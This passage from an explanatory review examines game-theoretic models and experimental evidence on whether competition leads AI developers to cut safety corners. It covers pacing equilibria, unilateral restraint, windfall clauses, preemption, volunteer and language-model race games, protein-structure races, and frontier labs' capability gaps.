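This seems to conflict with the 2013 result that a smaller lead makes a race more dangerous. If a leader with a lead of 0.4 shared enough to halve it, its safety at an enmity of e = 1 would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. Sharing might also build trust, but enmity would have to fall to 0.5 to restore the original safety. The results differ because a team in the 2013 model can still pull ahead after sharing by dropping precautions, whereas in Gan's version every later gain also reaches its rivals. Sharing that brings labs level without stopping them from pulling ahead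 again could make the race closer and more dangerous.

Gan lists several ways in which real publication falls short of this ideal. A lab that delays publishing gets a head start as long as the delay. At Gan's value for the decisiveness of the contest, a six-month lead over two evenly matched rivals would raise a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 44 per cent. A lab that keeps research private also regains its reason to speed up. The arrangement isn't self-enforcing either, because a lab that expected its rivals to publish everything could gain by holding back a discovery.

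Gan's model doesn't account for published findings also reaching foreign rivals. If those rivals published nothing in return, the domestic labs would be helping competitors who could still get ahead of them. Gan also treats catastrophe as the result of a misaligned AI system that its developers can't control. The model therefore leaves out people who would deliberately use published findings to cause harm, and that risk might be the strongest reason against publishing.

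Labs could publish only their safety findings, but these can also change what rivals are willing to do. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may reduce the shared risk by less than expected, or even increase it. In the earlier example, suppose published safety work turned half of the follower's potential disasters into harmless failures. At e = 0.3, deploying would be worth 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.715, just above the 0.7 from waiting, so the follower would deploy and the danger from its choice would rise from zero to 15 per cent. At e = 0.6, the follower would have deployed anyway, so the same findings would cut the danger from 30 to 15 per cent.

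## Can competing developers slow down without being forced?

Two rivals can slow down without a government or contract forcing them to if each would lose more from a renewed race than it could gain by starting one. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for two firms that care only about profit, this depends mainly on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety. The firms race when the danger is low, can slow down together when it is high, and may do either in between, depending on what each expects of the other.

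### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Each firm's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). The safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of the institutions that deal with AI, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A firm at the threshold can move at speed g forever, improving its systems without creating any risk.

Once the more capable firm has passed the threshold, existing systems stay dangerous even during a pause, until the threshold rises to their level of capability.

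Development itself costs nothing in the model. Progress raises a firm's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together.

Suppose that racing raises a firm's own profit by 30 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 20 per cent, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year, which is 5 points more than if both slow to the threshold, the speed at which safety advances. A firm that slows to the threshold while its rival keeps racing gives up 15 points of growth, because it loses half of its own 30 per cent gain and its rival still lowers its profit by the full 20 per cent.

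If the hazard above the threshold is constant, these two numbers are the cutoffs:

- Below 5 per cent a year, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing together. Racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between 5 and 15 per cent, both would earn more by pacing together, but a firm whose rival always races does best to race as well. Racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 15 per cent, a firm with a small lead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never stops racing. Pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing whatever happens is not.

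The cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh compare the cutoffs with an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth the same to the firms.

The racing strategy is to go at full speed in every situation. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may race a little further, then waits for its rival or for safety to catch up, unless it does better by racing forever. Firms that are level with each other race when they are below the safety threshold and keep pace with it once they reach it. If they are above it, they pause unless it is too far below them.

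With a hazard of 10 per cent a year and a discount rate of 20 per cent, two evenly matched firms would pause if safety research could catch up within about 2.3 years. If it needed longer, both would race. A firm that has gone far beyond what safety research can handle may therefore have less reason to pause than one that has gone only slightly beyond it.

In the middle range, the firms face a coordination game. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, two firms that are level each expect to earn 16 per cent more by pacing than by racing. But a firm that is slightly ahead and slows down while its rival is committed to racing ends up 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start. That loss is small, but a firm that expects its rival to race still has no reason to slow down.

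Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one departs from the threshold. Below the lower cutoff, no threat can make pacing last, because a firm that races always gets at least what it would if both raced. Fudenberg and Koh can rule out every other kind of restraint only when firms discount the future heavily. In the 30 and 20 per cent example, their condition requires the discount rate and the hazard to total more than 130 per cent a year.

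Cooperation can also be unsafe. If the firms are patient enough, part of the middle range has equilibria in which they take turns developing at a dangerous speed, and both firms prefer these to pacing.

### What makes pacing easier

Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs, because firms that pace give up less growth. If the threshold moved at 80 per cent of full speed instead of 50, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 2 and 6 per cent, and a hazard of 10 per cent would rule out the racing equilibrium. If the danger instead starts from zero at the threshold and rises steadily beyond it, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, so racing can remain an equilibrium even when the threshold moves at almost full speed.

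*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models labs that have no safe speed to settle at. In this model, more productive safety research makes labs go faster because it leaves less danger for an extra month of delay to remove.

Patient firms have more reason to choose pacing when the hazard grows with distance, because the worst danger of a race comes late and impatient firms give it little weight. When the hazard is constant, patience doesn't change the cutoffs.

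Pacing is harder when rivals can see a firm's progress only after a lag. In this version of the model, a new system becomes visible, earns money or creates danger only once the firm deploys it. A firm can race in secret during the lag and build a lead before its rival responds.

The firms can tolerate a longer lag when the hazard is higher. With a discount rate of 20 per cent, the formula gives a maximum lag of about eight months at a hazard of 6 per cent, just above the lower cutoff, and about four years at a hazard of 10 per cent. At hazards of 15 per cent or more, the firms can sustain pacing however long the lag. Even then, mutual racing remains an equilibrium in this version.

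Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models, follow their internal research. But they assume a system is harmless until it is deployed, so their model leaves out accidents with systems that only the firm is using.

Slow or unreliable information about a rival does more damage when a firm cannot restart after stopping. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, models two firms in this position. A firm that stops adds no further danger and keeps earning from what it has already built. If each firm sees the other's progress perfectly and both know that they are rational, they do not race forever, though competition can lead them to go further than a single firm would. If each firm's information about the other is very unreliable, a firm that stops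 cannot expect its rival to notice in time to stop too, so both may race until disaster is certain.

In that paper, trust is a firm's confidence that its rival is rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Neither paper models more than two firms, so neither shows what a third would change. A leader that paused would have to trust two followers to stop when they caught up, and either could break the arrangement. But a third firm might also make an all-out race less profitable for everyone, which would give firms a stronger reason to keep pacing. Which effect is larger would depend on how the third firm changes the others' profits.

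### What one lab can achieve alone

A developer might slow down first and hope that the others follow. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the others follow if its commitment to slow down is convincing, and UChicago Harris reports that every firm can end up better off. A government project that put safety ahead of speed could also make private developers more cautious. In their abstract, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that commitments and a cautious government project can improve welfare in some environments.

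The response is less dependable in Gan's model. When one lab slows, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize. This gives the rival less reason to hurry, because any further gain is smaller relative to what it already expects, and it would lose more in a disaster. But with three or more labs, the rival's chance of winning also moves closer to one half, where a month's lead shifts the odds most, and this gives it more reason to hurry.

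For a small amount of restraint, the first effect is larger, and rivals slow down, if

Π/B > N(N − 2),

where, as before, Π is the prize, B the value of each surviving lab's business and N the number of labs. With two labs the condition always holds. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times the business, with four more than 8 times and with five more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller than that, rivals speed up.

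Suppose one of three labs holds back enough to raise a rival's chance of winning from 33 to 40 per cent. If the prize is worth 9 times the business, the contest's reward for arriving a month earlier falls from 3.75 to 3.52 per cent of the rival's expected payoff. If the prize is worth the same as the business, the reward rises from 1.25 to 1.29 per cent. Both changes are small, so in this model one lab's restraint has little effect on a rival's incentive to hurry unless that restraint is drastic.

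Gan's main scenario has three labs and a prize worth exactly 3 times the business, so rivals do not react to slight restraint by one lab, but they do slow down in response to larger cuts. The table compares restraint by one lab with a common rule that holds all three to the same research share.

| Research share under restraint | Rivals' share if one lab restrains itself | Catastrophe, one lab restrained | Catastrophe, common rule |
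|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In each case, the single lab achieves 27 to 30 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Most of this comes from the lab itself creating less danger. In the last row, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 per cent if its rivals had stayed at 50 per cent, so their response accounts for only about 4 points of the 18-point fall.

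Holding back hurts the lab that does it. By the model's formulas, its chance of winning the prize drops from 33 to about 1 per cent. Even after counting everyone's better chance of survival, its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles. Rivals would welcome this sacrifice but have little reason to match it.

The common rule would give each of the three labs more than three times its expected payoff in the race, but a voluntary pledge to follow the same rule would not hold. If two labs kept to 0.06 per cent and the third went back to 50 per cent, the third would raise its expected payoff by about 40 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 6 to about 40 per cent.

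Gan's result is bleaker than Fudenberg and Koh's, partly because Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole period and so cannot threaten to start racing again if a rival breaks its word. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can make that threat, which can support pacing. Real developers can change their plans, but only after they find out what a rival has done.

The common rule in the last row would stretch the takeoff period from 18 to 69 months, which governments or companies might not accept. If the rule could add at most 12 months, the best choice would leave a 47 per cent probability of catastrophe, still lower than the 57 per cent from one lab stopping almost completely. Gan also warns that an agreement between competitors on pace raises questions of competition law.

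Labs could agree on safety work without limiting their speed. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 10 per cent, the labs increase their research from 50 to 59 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 68 per cent. At the 25 per cent safety share discussed earlier, the probability is 54 per cent. By the same equations, the probability would have been about 46 per cent if the labs had kept their research at 50 per cent, so the extra research cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction in risk.

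### Agreeing in advance to share the winnings

Developers could also sign a windfall clause, a pledge to donate part of any enormous profits. This would make winning less valuable rather than limit speed, and it works like lower enmity in the 2013 model.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines whether firms would sign such a clause voluntarily. It assumes that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to give up profits while a rival keeps all of its own. Each firm therefore only has to compare a race in which every firm has signed with one in which none has.

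If firms sign before they know who is ahead and pledge the whole windfall, winning brings no private gain, so every firm chooses complete safety. The drawback is that the winner gives everything away. How much this matters depends on how highly the firms value the causes that receive the money.

In this model, with two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, firms gain by signing the clause as long as they consider the donation no more than about 42 per cent as bad as a disaster. With five firms, the limit rises to about 67 per cent because the race without a clause is more dangerous. Firms would then sign even if they liked the donation less than a rival's victory.

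Firms can also sign such a pledge once they know one another's capabilities. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a donation seen as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, pledging half of the windfall raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to about 0.51. A pledge of 71 per cent is just enough to make complete safety the leader's best choice, and raises its payoff to 0.71. A larger pledge would cost the leader more without making it any safer.

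Under the model's own payoffs, a firm that turned out to be well ahead would gain by withdrawing, although the paper concludes that firms that signed early would have no reason to withdraw later. In the two-firm case, a leader that has pledged everything gets 0.6 under the clause, but would get more without it whenever its lead exceeded 0.3, which happens in 72 per cent of races. A smaller pledge would tempt fewer leaders to withdraw but would not always secure complete safety.

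### Would a worse disaster make them stop?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger makes firms more willing to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a December 2025 paper that was still a draft in May 2026, reaches the opposite conclusion about the size of the disaster. It models two players, usually taken to be states, each deciding whether to deploy AGI before the other does.

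Suppose that a safe AGI is worth 100 to the player that deploys it first and nothing to the other, and that deployment costs 10. The AGI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, it causes a disaster in which each player loses 200. The player that goes first expects a payoff of 60 − 80 − 10 = −30. A player that waits while its rival deploys expects −80, which is 50 worse.

If the loss from a disaster is 1,000 instead, going first gives −350 and waiting gives −400. The difference is still 50. The expected loss from disaster is the same either way, so it doesn't change the decision, however large it is.

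If each player would lose more than 125 in a disaster, both would be better off if neither deployed. As the disaster gets worse, they deploy at an expected loss in more situations. If each would lose 200, this happens when AGI is worth between about 17 and 150. If each would lose 1,000, the upper end rises to about 680.

If a player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, the size of the disaster matters again, but now the worse a player thinks the disaster would be, the more reason it has to race to deploy first. If the rival's system had only a 50 per cent chance of being safe, the advantage of going first would rise from 50 to 70 at a disaster cost of 200, and to 150 at a cost of 1,000.

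Sharing the prize can remove the incentive to deploy too early, but the loser's share has to be large. The paper's formula gives the loser 47 per cent of AGI's value at a disaster cost of 200 and 49 per cent at 1,000. Alternatively, a regulator could make a player post a deposit that it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. The deposit that fully corrects the incentive is twice what a disaster would cost each player. According to the paper, nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe, but smaller deposits would still discourage some deployments.

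The two models partly disagree because Fudenberg and Koh vary how likely a disaster is, while the cancellation concerns how much damage it does. In the preemption model, a less reliable AGI does discourage deployment slightly, since the winner is less likely to collect the prize. If the chance that AGI is safe fell from 60 to 30 per cent, the lowest value of AGI at which a player would deploy would double from about 17 to 33.

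The models differ more fundamentally on whether holding back makes anyone safer. In the preemption model it does not, because the rival deploys the same kind of system at the same time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down reduces the danger until its rival catches up, and permanently if the rival then slows down too.

The cancellation disappears if one player becomes more careful when the other stands aside. Suppose it feels less hurried and tests its system for longer, which raises the chance of safety from 60 to 80 per cent. If a disaster causes a loss of 200, waiting gives −40, still worse than the −30 from going first. If the loss is 1,000, waiting gives −200 and going first gives −350. Waiting is the better choice whenever the loss is above 250.

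Abraham and colleagues found that a high perceived risk could make cooperation stable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* attributes the difference between this result and its own to timing. In Abraham and colleagues' model, players choose before the race begins, when each can still influence whether the other starts. In the preemption model, the race is already under way and each player assumes that its rival will rush.

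Better monitoring could move a real race from one situation to the other. A leader that could verify that its rival was years from a usable system could stop worrying about being overtaken and take time over safety. But a laggard that learned from the same monitoring that its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system.

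## Do people cut more corners when they face rivals?

Race models predict what developers would do if they responded to rewards and risks exactly as the equations specify. Researchers have tested how players actually behave by running a simplified AI race with paid volunteers and with AI language models. These experiments show how players react to a rival, but they don't compare racing with working alone. The stronger evidence that rivalry reduces care comes from biologists competing to publish first.

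### How unsafe play spreads

Both experiments build on the game in *To regulate or not*, in which two players race to develop a technology. They share a small benefit each round, and the first to finish takes a large prize. A safe player needs W rounds to finish. An unsafe player avoids the cost of safety work and moves s times as fast, so it needs W/s rounds. But with probability p, an unsafe player suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned, while a safe rival keeps its earnings.

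The players in this model imitate each other instead of calculating their best reply. Each of the 100 players has a strategy, such as always playing safe, and earns an average payoff against the others. From time to time, a player compares its payoff with another player's and may copy the other's strategy. The chance of copying is one half if they earn the same, and rises as the other player's payoff increases. Occasionally, a player switches to a random strategy.

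If random switches are rare, nearly everyone uses the same strategy most of the time. The outcome then depends on how easily a single newcomer with a different strategy can take over. In a large population, the strategy that spreads more easily is the one that earns more against an even mix of the two.

Suppose unsafe play is 1.5 times as fast, and the race is short enough for the prize to dwarf the earnings from each round. The model averages payoffs over the length of the race, so a prize that arrives sooner counts for more. If two safe players get 1 each, the other payoffs are as follows:

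- An unsafe player gets 3(1 − p) against a safe one, which gets almost nothing.
- Two unsafe players get 1.5(1 − p) each.

Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones when 1.5(1 − p) is less than 1, that is, when p is above 33 per cent. But against an even mix, a safe player averages 0.5 and an unsafe one averages 2.25(1 − p), so safe play spreads only when p is above 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, everyone would be better off if all played safe, yet unsafe play takes over. For any speed s, this range runs from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/(3s).

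Below the range, the players gain from speed even after allowing for setbacks, so a rule forcing them to be safe would leave them worse off, counting only their own payoffs and not harm to anyone else. Above the range, safe behavior spreads without a rule.

With the same payoffs, the range covers two different games. Where p is 67 per cent or lower, playing unsafe earns more against either kind of rival, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Where p is between 67 and 78 per cent, playing safe earns more against a safe rival, so the race is a coordination game. Unsafe play still spreads in this second game because a safe player loses the whole prize to an unsafe rival.

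The model also includes players that start safe and then copy their rival's last move. This strategy often protects cooperation in repeated games, but it doesn't help in a short race, because the rival gets ahead with its first unsafe move and the copier, moving at the same speed afterwards, never catches up. Inspections don't help much either, because an unsafe player that gets caught loses only that round's earnings and can still win the prize.

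More players make the problem worse. With N players, the upper end of the range becomes

1 − 1/(s × N × H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

At s = 1.5, the upper end is 78 per cent for two players, 88 per cent for three and 94 per cent for five, while the lower end stays at 33 per cent. One unsafe player is enough to take the prize from everyone who plays safe, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

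In a supplementary version of the model, a setback also wipes out a safe rival's earnings, and the range for short races stays the same. A safe player that meets an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so it has little left to lose. The result therefore doesn't cover a disaster much worse than losing the race.

In very long races, where earnings from each round matter more than the prize, the model's players can be too careful. With the paper's usual values and no inspections, two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones if p is below 50 per cent, but safety spreads once p is above 25 per cent. Between those values, the researchers recommend encouraging risk. That advice depends on a doubtful entry in the payoff table. A copier with an unsafe rival is itself unsafe in every round but the first, yet the table gives it no risk of a setback. If it faced the same risk as its rival, copiers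 would prevail only when p is above 50 per cent, and the range in which players are too careful would disappear.

### Volunteers in a two-player race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a preprint from July 2026, reports an experiment completed by 340 of the 471 people recruited online. Each participant represented a company and had one rival. In every round, both chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, then saw each other's choice. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round.

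Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players earned only 0.6 to 2.4 units from a single round.

Only the winner, or players who tied, could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds they had played unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a player who was unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20 per cent risk.

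These rules make a tiny lead very valuable. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the winner's risk would be only 10 per cent. The player would earn about 99 units on average, compared with 59 from playing safe throughout and sharing the prize.

Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. From the second round on, the average participant in both groups chose the unsafe move 56 per cent of the time. Before collecting data, the researchers had registered a prediction that people would be more careful at the higher risk. The result is surprising because two players who are always unsafe can expect about 27 units each when the maximum is 60 per cent, but only 7 when it is 90 per cent.

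The researchers had also predicted that a participant's attitude to risk would influence unsafe play. They measured this attitude by asking each person to choose one of six gambles before the race, but the choice did not predict how unsafely people played.

After seeing the first results, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent. Its members played unsafe 64 per cent of the time, significantly more than the other two groups in a simple comparison. But that comparison treats paired players as independent, even though they were reacting to each other. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that account for the pairing and for participants' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The new group also played later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two groups.

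The researchers then looked for patterns they had not planned to test. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rival. After a rival's unsafe move, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent.

This link is weaker in a regression that accounts for each pair's general level of risk-taking. For someone who had just played safe, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of playing unsafe next by 1.3 instead of 1.9, and the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players took many risks throughout.

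The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each extra step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by 26 per cent. This effect was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the regression left out participants' first-round choices. After participants had made an unsafe choice themselves, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were more likely to make another. Only the first pattern fits the 2013 model, in which a leader can be more careful as its lead grows.

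Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because players get ahead by playing unsafe. A player who habitually takes risks will often be ahead, even if being ahead makes people more careful. Under these rules, players who are behind have a good financial reason to take risks, because only winners suffer setbacks and a gamble that fails to close the gap costs nothing.

The experiment varied the private risk, but everyone had exactly one rival and played for the same prize. It therefore can't show whether rivalry made people less careful. They might have chosen the unsafe move just as often without a rival, because it paid more in every round.

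Other contest experiments have varied the competition itself. According to a review in the same preprint, people often take greater risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes more of the reward. The size of the effect depends on the rules and on who is playing.

### Language models playing the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, an August 2026 preprint, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues gave the two-player game to seven AI language models. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe play was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, which was close to the human average of 56. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

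The table shows how often players chose the unsafe move at each level of maximum risk. The human figures exclude the first round. The first row is a prediction from an imitation model of the experiment. The model adds a strategy that starts with an unsafe move and then copies the rival.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
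| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Neither people nor these five language models showed the sudden switch to safety that the imitation model predicts. That prediction assumes that players reliably copy whoever earns more. The model comes closest to the human results when players hardly respond to payoffs, copying someone who earns 50 units more only 62 per cent of the time.

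Claude Opus 5 did switch, from almost always choosing the unsafe option at a maximum risk of 10 per cent to almost never choosing it at 90 per cent. Its overall rate implies that it was mostly safe at 60 per cent too. This is close to the pattern that earns the most for two identical players, who do better by both staying safe at the two higher levels of risk. But two copies of one model tend to make the same choices, which makes cooperation easier, so the result doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 would be as careful against a rival that behaved differently.

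Players with similar averages can behave very differently. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. The rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people, but only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. For GPT-5-nano, the most important factor was its position in the race. The statistical model's predictions of human choices were only slightly better than chance.

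People also varied much more than the models. When the researchers sorted the first five rounds of every race into eleven common patterns, people's races fell into all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Claude Opus 5's races fell into only two, and in both, the two players began with safe moves.

The language models played unsafely far more often when told to act as a very bold executive than as a very cautious one. The difference ranged from 50 to 98 percentage points across models. Because a sentence in the instructions can reverse how a model plays, unsafe play in this game is poor evidence that the model has a fixed attitude to risk.

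It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested how well a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. The seven models may have done better, but making plausible moves doesn't prove that they knew what was at stake.

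Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the number of companies rose. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent.

Adding a company to these races adds a rival, but it also lowers what each company earns when all of them are safe. The companies share a fixed benefit of 4 units in each round, and each gives up 1 unit to be safe. If everyone is safe, each company earns 0.33 units a round in a group of three, earns nothing in a group of four and loses 0.2 in a group of five. The experiment had no matching two-company races, and it ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

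In the larger races, a player's position is hard to interpret. Without special instructions, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. When it was instructed to be bold, the pattern reversed, and it was unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the bolder players had already taken the lead by playing unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same in every position.

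### Biologists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, a peer-reviewed article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Hill and Stein (2025) examined whether this competition makes their work worse. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records when teams worked on each structure and contains scores for how well the structure fits the experimental data. One of these scores, resolution, is an objective measure of how fine a detail the data can show.

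In Hill and Stein's model, a team that works longer produces a better protein structure but is more likely to lose the race. Proteins that promise more recognition attract more teams, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work the most.

To test this, they estimated each structure's potential by predicting its future citations from facts that scientists knew before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They measured competition by finding teams that were working on the same structure at the same time. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with structures at the 10th.

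Structures with high potential were 4 percentage points more likely to be part of a race, an increase of 60 per cent. Teams finished these structures more than two months sooner, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

The main doubt is whether important proteins are simply harder to study, but adjusting for measures of complexity hardly changed the results. Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, whose federally funded scientists aim to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish only about 20 per cent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 per cent for other scientists, so they have less reason to hurry. Difficulty should affect both kinds of team equally, but quality fell more steeply as a protein's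 potential rose among the scientists competing for publication.

They also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several sciences, randomly varying how much competition each respondent believed a project faced. Respondents who believed a project was very competitive chose to work faster and make fewer quality checks. The random assignment makes this the most direct test of the effect of rivalry, although people may act differently in a real project.

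The archive evidence is less direct because it compares projects by their potential, not by their number of rivals. The frequency of recorded races rises by 4 percentage points, while quality falls by 0.7 standard deviations. Each race would have to lower quality by about 17 standard deviations to explain the whole drop, so most of it must have another cause. Fear of rivals is a plausible one, since teams keep their progress secret and can't tell whether they are alone. Some races may also go unrecorded because the losing team gives up.

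This pressure exists even though losing does limited harm. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that winners receive more attention, but losing teams are only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish. Scientists appear to cut corners for a much smaller prize than the one in most AI race models.

Later teams eventually make up most of the lost quality, usually by repeating the whole experiment, which typically costs $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion in total since the archive opened in 1971. Allowing for different costs per experiment widens the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

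### How far the evidence applies to AI

The biologists' choice is much like a developer's decision about how long to test a system before release. If developers behave the same way, they will rush the systems they expect to be most valuable. Those may also be the most capable systems, and so the ones that most need testing.

The main difference is that another team can redo a poor protein structure, while nobody could undo a permanent AI disaster. Permanence would make rushing more harmful, but it would also give developers a reason for restraint that biologists don't have. The volunteers and language models also lacked that reason, because a setback affected only the player who took the risk. So none of these studies tests whether people ignore the danger their speed creates for others, and that neglect drives much of the risk in models of a shared disaster.

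The effect of competition also depends on what customers want. Scientists who use protein structures want them to be accurate, and the archive publishes the quality scores, but competing teams still cut corners. In other markets, the customer may prefer a less careful service. A driver wants their car to pass its emissions test, and a company that pays for its own credit rating wants a high one. A strict inspector or rating agency could lose business to a more lenient rival.

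Companies that buy access to an AI model usually want it to be reliable, as in Tsoy's model. But when a frontier lab hires outside evaluators, the lab is the customer. Competition between evaluators could then favour the most lenient, unless a regulator or some other independent body chooses who tests the lab's systems.

The volunteers were also in a very different situation from a frontier lab. They competed anonymously for a £2 prize in a race that took minutes. They couldn't talk to their rival, sign an agreement or lose customers after an accident, and no regulator could step in. A lab's staff may also care about safety for its own sake, or believe their company is more careful than its rivals. These differences could make real developers either more or less cautious than the volunteers, so the labs' own testing and release decisions are better evidence of how they respond to competition.

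## Have frontier labs done less safety work as competition grew?

Frontier labs compete much more closely than they did in 2023. Since then, some have shortened their tests, published safety documents late or withdrawn a promise to pause. The same labs have also built stronger safeguards and invited more outside testing. Nobody has measured how much of either change is due to competition.

### How close the competition has become

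The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one score per AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and held the top score for about a year. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

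In many of these changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. By Epoch AI's scores, the top model changed six times from GPT-5's release in August 2025 to June 2026, but the top company changed only twice. Google took the lead in November 2025, and OpenAI regained it 23 days later. Some changes were also too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by half a point, but each score has a margin of error of several points.

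The table shows each company's best score in June 2026. The last column converts the gap into time, assuming progress of 15 points a year, the average pace since April 2024 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*.

| Company | Best score | Points behind | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | 0 | none |
| Anthropic | 161.0 | 0.3 | 1 week |
| Google | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5 months |
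| Meta | 154.6 | 6.7 | 5 months |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 8.1 | 6 months |
| Z.ai | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 months |
| Moonshot | 151.4 | 9.9 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek | 149.7 | 11.6 | 9 months |
| xAI | 148.9 | 12.4 | 10 months |

The number of competitors, N, therefore depends on how far behind the leaders a lab can be and still count. Two labs were tied for the lead, four were within six months of it and nine were within ten months. In a race model, N should count every developer that could still win, so the right cutoff depends on how large a gap a follower can close.

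A snapshot also exaggerates some gaps, because labs release models at different times. Google's best score came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was only 0.8 points behind the leader when it was released in February. The index covers only models that Epoch AI could test, so a lab may have a better model in-house.

Companies that let anyone download and run their models are a little further behind. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best of these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points from January 2026. It estimates this lag at four months, up from three in an earlier study. At the average pace of progress, 8 points would take more than six months, so the lags in the table are rough. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with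 a range of four to 14 months.

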